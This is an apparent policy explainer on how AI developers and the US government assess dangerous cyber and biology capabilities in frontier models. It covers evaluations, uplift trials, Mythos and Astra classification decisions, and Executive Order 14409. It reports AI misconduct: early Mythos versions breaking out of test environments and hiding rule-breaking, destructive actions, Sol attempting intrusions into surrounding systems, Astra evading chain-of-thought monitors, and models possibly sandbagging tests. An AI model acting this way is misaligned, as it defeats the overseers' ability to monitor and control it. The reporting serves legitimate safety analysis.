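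GPT-6.2 Astra still solved it in all twelve attempts, with its cyber safeguards switched off. That implies a true success rate of at least about 78% on this network, at 95% confidence. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

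The result is stronger evidence than Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones, because the model had to find a route that nobody had prepared. It also seems to go further than Irregular's finding about hardened targets, although the two organisations may not mean the same thing by "hardened". But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) lists several limits. The network was smaller than a typical company's and had no internet connection or live security team. Such a team might have noticed an intruder during a 15-hour attack. A configuration error also gave the models access to internal resources that AISI had meant to keep out of reach, though neither model obtained login credentials from it.

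### How much effort testers make

A model's score depends partly on how hard testers try to draw out its abilities, a process called elicitation. Testers can give the model hacking tools, write better instructions, train it further on the task or let it work for longer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have no standard method, so their results are hard to compare.

Letting a model work for longer can greatly improve its results. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no special technical skill for this. Newer models also did better with the same limit. On The Last Ones, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed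 9.8.

Testers sometimes deliberately limit how much work a model can do on a task. When AISI measured the trend in hacking ability, it allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare old and new models on equal terms. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. A low limit is reasonable for measuring progress but a poor choice for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because an attacker would not keep to it.

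Companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own models, because making little effort tends to produce lower scores, which may put a model in a lower class with fewer restrictions on sales. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether the model is weak or was poorly tested, so the tools, time and number of attempts used in testing matter as much as the score. A model may also recognise a test or underperform in it, which is another reason to treat low scores with caution.

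### Trials with human participants

An uplift trial compares people who use an AI model with people who do the same work without it. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to the groups by chance, so that differences in skill or motivation tend to balance out. Trials come closer than other tests to measuring the "meaningful" help for novices that thresholds describe.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked on five tasks that together modelled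 the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the group that had the internet but no AI (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The AI group did better on some other measures. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 stages across four of the tasks, and 21 of those stages were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group.

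Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI may not have helped. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it only weakly suggests that they gave no help.

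Smaller trials are even less certain. Suppose that researchers put 20 people in each group, and that 20% succeed without AI and 40% succeed with it. AI appears to have doubled the success rate, a difference of 20 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much chance alone would move that difference from one trial to the next, is:

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 20 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 20) = √0.02 ≈ 0.14, or 14 points

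The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the result, from about −8 to +48 points, so AI could have slightly hindered people, had no effect or helped them a great deal. If a company reported only that the result was "not statistically significant", readers might wrongly take this to mean the model was safe. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 8 to 32 points, and the researchers could conclude that AI had helped.

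Trials of computer-based work have found much larger effects. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting relevant information despite the models' safeguards.

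That study also has weaknesses. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, did the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between having AI and going without. They knew when they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that more skilled users could have got more help. A determined attacker may therefore get more uplift than the study measured.

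The two results are compatible because the trials measured different things. A novice can get a correct answer from a chatbot and still fail to keep cells alive. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show someone how to move their hands. A company that relied only on computer-based trials could overestimate the danger from novices. If it relied only on the laboratory trial, it could overlook how AI helps with planning and analysis.

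Earlier trials had found little uplift even on written work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes one in which OpenAI gave 100 people tasks related to creating biological threats. Access to GPT-4 produced at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement. In another, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without AI models from summer 2023. The plans did not differ significantly in viability, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Better models probably explain part of the change since then, but the tasks also differed, so nobody can say how much of the change is due to the models.

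Long trials also take more time than companies leave between model releases. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, by which time the models it had tested were no longer the strongest. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running a trial about every six months to check whether quicker benchmarks predict real effects. It describes the need for skilled staff as a greater obstacle than cost. It also recommends trials with experts, because a model that does little for a novice could still help someone who already works in a laboratory.

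### Expert judgement

In a red-team exercise, experts question a model as an attacker might, follow up on surprising answers and judge how useful its help would be. They can examine things that a fixed test leaves out, but two experts may reach different conclusions, and other people cannot easily repeat their work.

Experts can also explain a puzzling result. Many researchers had put the lack of uplift in the laboratory trial down to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Specialists from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the participants' conversations with AI models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), they found that the models had also frequently given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong materials. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

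This affects how companies should use the trial. If bad advice was part of the problem, newer models may already provide more uplift than the trial found, whereas better models might have made little difference if the only obstacle had been a lack of manual skill. The reanalysis did not retest anyone in a laboratory, so it cannot show how much uplift newer models provide.

Expert predictions can be badly wrong. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) to predict the results of the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast success rates for novices were 12% without AI and 27% with it, while the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. This is only one trial, but it is a reason for caution when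 a company classes a model mainly on the opinion of a few specialists.

### Why companies write "cannot rule out"

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something. Showing that it cannot is much harder, because testers would have to consider every tool, method and budget a determined user might try.

Suppose a model attempts an attack 60 times and fails every time. If its true success rate were 5%, the chance of 60 failures would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, and a higher success rate would make that result even less likely. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 5%, but they have not shown that it is zero.

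A 5% success rate is serious if an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1%, testers would need about 300 runs with no successes. At $168 a run, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $50,000. Even then, an attacker with a 1% success rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

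These calculations assume that every attempt is independent and that the attacker works the same way as the testers. A real attacker could succeed more often by learning from failures and changing methods, or less often because defenders might notice the early attempts and block the rest. The figures therefore describe the uncertainty in the test, not the probability of a successful attack in the real world.

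Testers are more likely to find a rare ability if they give a model many attempts and count one success as a pass, but they can still miss it. With 16 attempts, the number OpenAI used in its network tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would pass only 56% of the time.

Tests can also become too easy for the models, a problem called saturation. To argue that a model lacks a capability, testers need a test that it fails. If it passes every test they have, they may be unable to show that it is below a threshold, even if they have no proof that it is above. In April, AISI warned that tests on undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish the most capable models from one another.

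When a company writes that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, it could mean that the model came close to the threshold, that the company had no test hard enough, or that it made too few attempts to be confident. The phrase gives no probability. Readers need the underlying results to know which explanation applies. The difference matters because a model that nearly completed a realistic attack is more worrying than one whose developer had no harder test to give it.

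There is a good argument for adding safeguards in all of these cases. Evidence from trials arrives slowly, and GovAI recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. The drawback is that companies will restrict some models unnecessarily, including for legitimate researchers. Better tests would reduce this problem by letting companies lift restrictions when the evidence justified it.

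### Measuring marginal risk

Even a convincing capability test does not show how much danger a new model adds beyond what people can already do. To judge this marginal risk, CSIS recommends recording which obstacle the model removes, how much faster or easier it makes the harmful work, and which physical obstacles remain. It also recommends asking whether the same ability helps defenders.

The comparison group determines what a trial can show. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that Beam's developers ran to judge the marginal risk of releasing the model. They asked 20 novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, an existing model. The participants did not know which model they had and did no laboratory work. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one unusual result strongly influenced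 the comparison.

The developers nevertheless concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The comparison cannot support this because no group worked without an AI model, so both models could have helped a great deal. With ten people in each group, the trial could also have missed a substantial difference between the models.

A better design would have three groups: one with only the internet, one with the best model already available, and one with the new model. The gap between the internet group and the new model's group would show the total uplift from AI, and the gap between the two AI groups would show what the new model adds. Researchers would need more participants, because the difference between two good models is probably smaller than that between a good model and none.

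The answer can also change within months as other models catch up. AISI's internal tests in 2025 put open-weight models six to ten months behind the frontier in cyber capability. AISI later found that the gap had narrowed, but cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

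## Who decides inside a company, and how were Mythos and Astra classed?

People inside the company class a model by judging what its test scores mean. They also decide whether the safeguards are strong enough and whether to release the model. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September after placing it at the company's highest level of cyber capability.

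### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a warning score that staff choose in advance. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a deeper study. OpenAI treats the decision as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a high score alone does not determine the outcome.

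If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could still happen and how well each protection works. The group then recommends release, more testing or stricter conditions.

The group's advice is not binding. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, so a member who opposes a release can be reappointed only by the people who wanted it.

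Unlike the advisory group, the board of directors can overrule the chief executive, either by reversing a decision or by ordering a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* announced in 2024 that the committee would become an independent oversight committee, chaired by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter. However, the committee learns about safety evaluations through briefings from company leadership. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, and report suspected violations.

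In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Senior staff now handle the risks subject by subject, but there is disagreement over whether a single team still puts their findings together.

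Anthropic relies more on one official, its Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer receives evaluation results and internal feedback and makes a determination, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a summary of the company's policy. An internal Stress-Testing Team can read the passages Anthropic removes from its published risk report on Mythos, and comments on whether the removals were justified. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have a say only in certain decisions, such as those based on what rivals are doing. Google also approves its safety cases internally. Outside testers supply evidence to these companies but have no vote on a release.

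### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it would not make the model generally available because of its "large increase in capabilities." Instead, it offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic's main concern was cybersecurity. According to *After Mythos*, an article by ARI, a US group that campaigns for AI regulation, Anthropic reported that Mythos had found zero-days in major software, including bugs that had survived decades of review, and had exploited some of them. Anthropic's chief science officer said that these skills did not come from specialised training, and that hacking was one of many areas in which Mythos surpassed earlier models. Other companies could therefore expect the same skills to emerge as their own models improved.

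*Overview*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that Mythos solved every task in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and scored 0.83 on CyberGym, another cyber benchmark. Because Mythos solved every task, Cybench could not measure the limit of its abilities. The flaws in real software were more informative because nobody had planted them for the model to find.

Anthropic argued for withholding Mythos because software makers need time to write repairs and their customers need time to install them. If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone at once, attackers could have started searching for flaws on the same day as defenders. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, predicted "chaos" if anyone with a credit card could use it, with working attacks on essentially all software. That prediction goes further than the published findings, which cover particular programs, but a few serious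 flaws in widely used software would be enough to justify a delay.

According to the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", which are Anthropic's written thresholds. Readers debate this statement in *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*. One reading is that the policy failed to control the release of a dangerous model. A commenter replies that Anthropic limited the release because the model posed a specific threat, and that the policy exists for other dangers.

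The commenter is right that the policy does not cover cyber offence, so Anthropic could have sold Mythos to the public under it. The company made its most important decision about a dangerous model that spring at its own discretion.

Critics also accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule that did apply. When it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report, its policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed the deadline. The dispute is partly about when a model counts as released if only selected partners have it.

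Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public but reported that its own staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other work in which it acts on its own. This use exposes the company to risks from how the model tends to behave as well as from what it can do. *Overview* reports that early versions broke out of test environments and concealed rule-breaking. The final version took destructive actions in 0.8% of tests, down from 25% for a model two generations older. However, a more capable model can do more damage when it does fail.

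Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In the first days of August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests of Astra showed large gains in programming and hacking. On the night of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the next day. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had also voluntarily told the White House it planned to delay the release.

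The August announcement was a precaution. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classed the model as Critical. The company classed it as Critical on September 1, after further tests, and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

The first striking result came from ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the code that fixed it, and has five attempts to turn the flaw into a working attack. One full success earns all the points for that flaw. Astra scored 100%, even when OpenAI set it to do as little reasoning as possible.

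OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be too high because the model had probably seen old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw that testers had given it, but succeeded with a different published flaw that it remembered. This counted as correct under the benchmark's rules, although it showed memory as well as skill.

OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended, so Astra could not have memorised them. According to OpenAI, Astra still took control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. It also found and used two zero-days that the testers had not known about. This result is stronger evidence than the perfect score, although all 20 flaws were in one piece of software.

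The system card gives results from several other tests. Irregular ran the last two.

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | Work out how programs function without their source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software similar to OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
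| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | Complete long attacks with many stages | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The threshold requires a model to work "without human intervention", and most benchmarks do not test this on real targets. OpenAI's security experts therefore gave Astra a goal, the source code and common research tools, and let it search for new flaws in widely used, well-defended software. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the search.

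One target was a web browser. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the normal protections. They told the model to adapt the attack to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours. The other target was the core of an operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws and used one to gain privileges it should not have had. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software makers.

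These experiments match the Critical threshold much more closely than a benchmark score does. But the threshold requires "many" targets, and a browser and an operating system are only two. Irregular's tests also produced zero-days in phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

A strict reader could therefore have put Astra just below Critical. OpenAI's reading is still reasonable, because software that billions of people use can be a critical target even if stronger systems exist. If OpenAI was wrong, it added safeguards that the model did not quite need, whereas wrongly classing Astra below Critical could have given attackers a new way into well-protected systems.

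### What OpenAI paused

The break-in at Hugging Face during a test in July showed why a Critical model needs protections while it is still in development, not only in the finished product. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had switched off its usual production safeguards for that test, and later concluded that they would have prevented the attack.

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to better isolate its research computers and extend its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that many Astra experiments were still on hold because they did not meet the new security rules. OpenAI's largest planned training run was also on hold. The company restarted that run on August 28 but continued to hold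 back some smaller ones.

The pause was partial, because training and testing that met the new rules could go ahead. OpenAI moved its safety work to the secure systems first. Under the framework, development halts only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, and the company announced stricter controls on the same day it said it could not rule out Critical.

The new controls included encryption of the model's files, restricted network access and automated monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The monitors check Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed for the monitored activity by about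 20%.

### How a Critical model could go on sale

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation about Astra after seeing an internal Safeguards Report, and leadership decided that the protections were sufficient for a public launch.

The company had to consider both that a person might use Astra for an attack and that Astra might attack something on its own. To address the first danger, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added automated checks on what users ask and what the model writes. It can also apply stricter rules to accounts that look risky. At first, only a small group of testers received Astra's most advanced cyber features. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged this limit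 would also block some legitimate defensive work.

These limits have a large effect. OpenAI asked Astra to write proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. The same underlying model completed 2.4% of the tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with the permissions that OpenAI gives vetted defenders.

Separately from this comparison, OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards, using a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about four-fifths fewer got through. Part of the gap comes from the test's design, because OpenAI built the prompts to defeat earlier models.

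An 8.5% failure rate would be too high if refusals were the only protection. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). OpenAI therefore also needs filters that block answers and staff who close accounts.

Four private testing organisations tried to defeat the combined protections. OpenAI told them the stage at which each attempt failed, which an ordinary attacker would not know, but none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. The company says it added protections against them and is still testing those protections.

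To reduce the danger of Astra acting on its own, OpenAI trained it to respect security limits and extended its internal monitoring to customers. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that a lack of failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

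OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. AISI also found that Astra had abilities that could help it avoid monitoring. AISI did not test whether the model could actually do so, and ran out of time for tests in which the model acts on its own. External monitoring runs while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor stops it.

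OpenAI's decision to release Astra is therefore easier to justify when the risk is misuse by customers than when it is misbehaviour by the model. The evidence on misuse includes several layers of protection and outsiders' attempts to break them. The evidence on misbehaviour depends more on simulated situations, which Astra may recognise as tests.

The standard for release was also loose. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives examples of safeguards for the High level but not for Critical. The company had expected to update the text before any model reached Critical, but it was still working on the update when Astra did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critique that also faulted the cyber thresholds, had already objected that the standard's wording, "sufficiently minimize", "sounds necessary and sufficient for any dangerous capability level". A company can always say that its safeguards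 meet such a standard, and outsiders have no agreed measure to show otherwise.

### Do companies gain from calling a model dangerous?

The usual worry about self-assessment is that a company will class its model too low to sell it. ARI cites an allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards that its High classification required, and argues that ambiguous wording in company frameworks can allow such lapses. The opposite suspicion is that companies exaggerate the danger. Calling a model too dangerous to release can make it sound worth paying for, impress investors, and give the company influence over new laws.

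Sceptics like to cite GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019, because people now regard it as harmless. Thezvi accepts the comparison but thinks the evidence differs. OpenAI had a general fear about what people might do with convincing text, whereas Anthropic had evidence of flaws in particular programs. Software makers can check whether a reported flaw exists, so a false report would soon embarrass Anthropic.

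Both companies accepted commercial losses, which is a further reason to doubt that the classifications were only publicity. Anthropic gave up sales of its strongest model to the general public, and OpenAI delayed both a product and its largest training run. But a company can gain enough from publicity to justify a delay. Astra went on sale less than four weeks after OpenAI first announced that it might be Critical, so the commercial loss was limited. Anthropic could also use Mythos to improve its own products while customers waited.

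Sceptics have a stronger argument when they question whether Mythos was unusual. One way to test this is to check whether smaller or older models can find the same flaws, but the result depends heavily on how much help researchers give them. A small model may recognise a flaw when shown the few lines of code that contain it, whereas Mythos had to search without being told where to look.

Suppose a program has 50,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw, and a small model recognises that flaw when shown it. If the model also raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound functions, searching the whole program would produce about 5,000 false alarms and one real discovery, and an expert would have to sort through them all. A fair reproduction would give Mythos and the small model the complete program and the same budget, then count the confirmed flaws and false alarms. If the small model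 did nearly as well under those conditions, withholding Mythos would have protected few people.

Outside tests compare models better than the companies' own announcements do, because they give several models the same exercise. On The Last Ones, an AISI test range, Mythos Preview sometimes succeeded where Claude Opus 4.6 always failed, which supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a real advance. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well as the first version of Mythos.

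OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-5.5, with safeguards. One exercise cannot show that the two models were equally dangerous, but the result weakens the idea that only Anthropic had a model of this kind. The companies also made different decisions after similar test results, which shows how much a company's own policy can matter.

Outside testing partly confirmed Astra's classification. In Irregular's tests, the model found serious, previously unknown flaws in real products but failed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI published both results, though a company interested only in publicity might have left out the failures. AISI later found that Astra could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, which makes it less likely that OpenAI had simply exaggerated the model's hacking skills.

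Self-assessment is more open to doubt when outsiders cannot easily check the threshold. OpenAI classed Astra as High in biology and chemistry and below High in AI self-improvement. In one biology test for the High level, Astra answered 63% of questions correctly, below the indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI counted refusals as correct, which raised the score to 90%. This rule made a higher classification more likely, so it did not make release easier.

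OpenAI had to choose thresholds for new tests for the Critical level in biology. After internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, it set a threshold of 0.60 on a test of predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40. On another test, about how coronaviruses enter cells, Astra scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI describes the thresholds as preliminary and difficult to set, and an independent body with the same results could reasonably have chosen lower ones.

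Outside testers can challenge such choices only if the company gives them access and enough time. They also see a model near the end of development, when the company has already spent heavily on it and wants to release it. ARI therefore argues that independent assessors should examine the most dangerous models before release, using evidence and assumptions that the developer must state in writing. In April 2026, little in US law would have forced another developer with a model like Mythos to hold it back.

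## How does the US government decide which models need review?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access* describes the order as a response to Mythos and other powerful models. The order created a voluntary review, led by national security agencies, for models with advanced hacking skills. Section 3 of the order contains the whole procedure in about a page.

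### Section 3, clause by clause

The opening of section 3 put three officials in charge of producing a test and a framework for using it within 60 days, by August 1: the Treasury secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They had to consult the White House's national cyber director and science adviser, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

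Clause (a) required the officials to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes this decision after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and other defence officials. None of these officials can veto the decision, and NIST is not among those consulted.

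The wording in the Federal Register is slightly unclear about whether the director determines the threshold, the status of each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal by Mingyan Liu, takes it to mean both.

The government considers only a model's hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects comments from their colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. One of them, Theo Bearman, wanted the government to also consider chemical, biological and nuclear abilities and automated AI research when designating models, so that it would notice those dangers before they materialised.

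The voluntary framework in clause (b) lets developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners, typically organisations that run critical infrastructure.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If a company plans to give a model to partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the government could have it from September 1, two months before the public. The period is "up to" 30 days, so a company that offered five days would still be within the terms of the order.

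A model that a company only uses internally has no release date to count back from. O'Brien asked the NSA to include such models, because companies use their strongest models internally first and sometimes never release them. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos internally.

Bearman also doubted that 30 days would always be enough, since outside testers have often run out of time. The main difficulty is preparing a hard enough test. AISI needed five months to prepare its Zero Energy network, while GPT-6 Astra's median run on it took 42.6 hours, so a month has room for about 17 runs one after another, and many more in parallel. A month may be enough if the NSA already has a hard enough test, but not if a new model solves all of its tests and the agency has to build another.

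Clause (c) rules out using section 3 to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can refuse to take part and still release its model. But the clause restricts only section 3, and section 5 of the order preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misclassified its model could not use the order to sue.

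Section 3 does not specify what should happen if the government finds that a model is dangerous. Under the company frameworks, a model's class brings duties such as stronger safeguards or a delay. The government only invites the developer of a covered model to share it early and to discuss who should receive it next.

*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, says the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also warns that storing sensitive details of many models on federal systems would attract hackers.

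Developers have reasons to take part, including closer cooperation with the agencies that defend US networks. Some had shared models before the framework existed. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and that Google said it had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

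### How the May draft differed

Trump had been expected to sign an earlier version of the executive order in May but shelved it. The May draft asked for access 90 days in advance, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, and officials made few substantive changes beyond shortening that period. Senior aides persuaded Trump that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. He approved the shorter period on a Monday night, and aides finished the text the next morning.

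According to Tom's Hardware, a still earlier, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report that described three camps within the administration. David Sacks, an adviser on AI, favoured innovation with few restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter limits on models such as Mythos because he feared foreign adversaries would turn them into weapons. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look.

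The third camp largely got its way. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the cut from 90 days to 30 the industry's "latest victory". The loss of the mandatory review probably mattered more. Companies could have refused a voluntary 90-day review, and the long delay would have given them a stronger reason to do so.

### Why critics want a civilian agency to lead

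The government already had an organisation that tested frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that new agreements allowed CAISI to test models before and after release. Yet the order does not mention CAISI. CAISI can contribute through NIST when the agencies design the process, but it has no formal part in deciding which models are covered. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to discuss this with Axios' *AI+ Government*.

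Critics who want CAISI to lead make three main arguments. The first is that a civilian agency can publish its methods and results, so other researchers can find its mistakes. CAISI has lost some of this advantage. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on models, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). The Congressional Research Service says NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not require public reporting.

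The second argument is that the NSA has a conflict of interest. It defends American systems but also spies on foreign ones, and a model that finds zero-days is useful for both. On June 5, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA therefore reviews products that its own analysts may want to use. It might press a company to keep a model from everyone else for longer than safety requires, or be reluctant to report a flaw it could exploit. The order provides for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but leaves them to the framework, which the public cannot read.

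The third is scope. A standards agency could assess biology, chemistry and automated research as well as hacking, while the NSA specializes in signals and computer security.

The argument for using the NSA is that it knows how states attack networks and has the secure facilities and cleared staff to run a classified test. CAISI would struggle to match this knowledge, and it also had leadership trouble in 2026, when a new director was reportedly forced out after four days. The NSA is probably better placed to design a hacking test, but CAISI could use the results to set the threshold or to judge each model against it, so the NSA doesn't have to do those jobs too.

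### The unpublished framework

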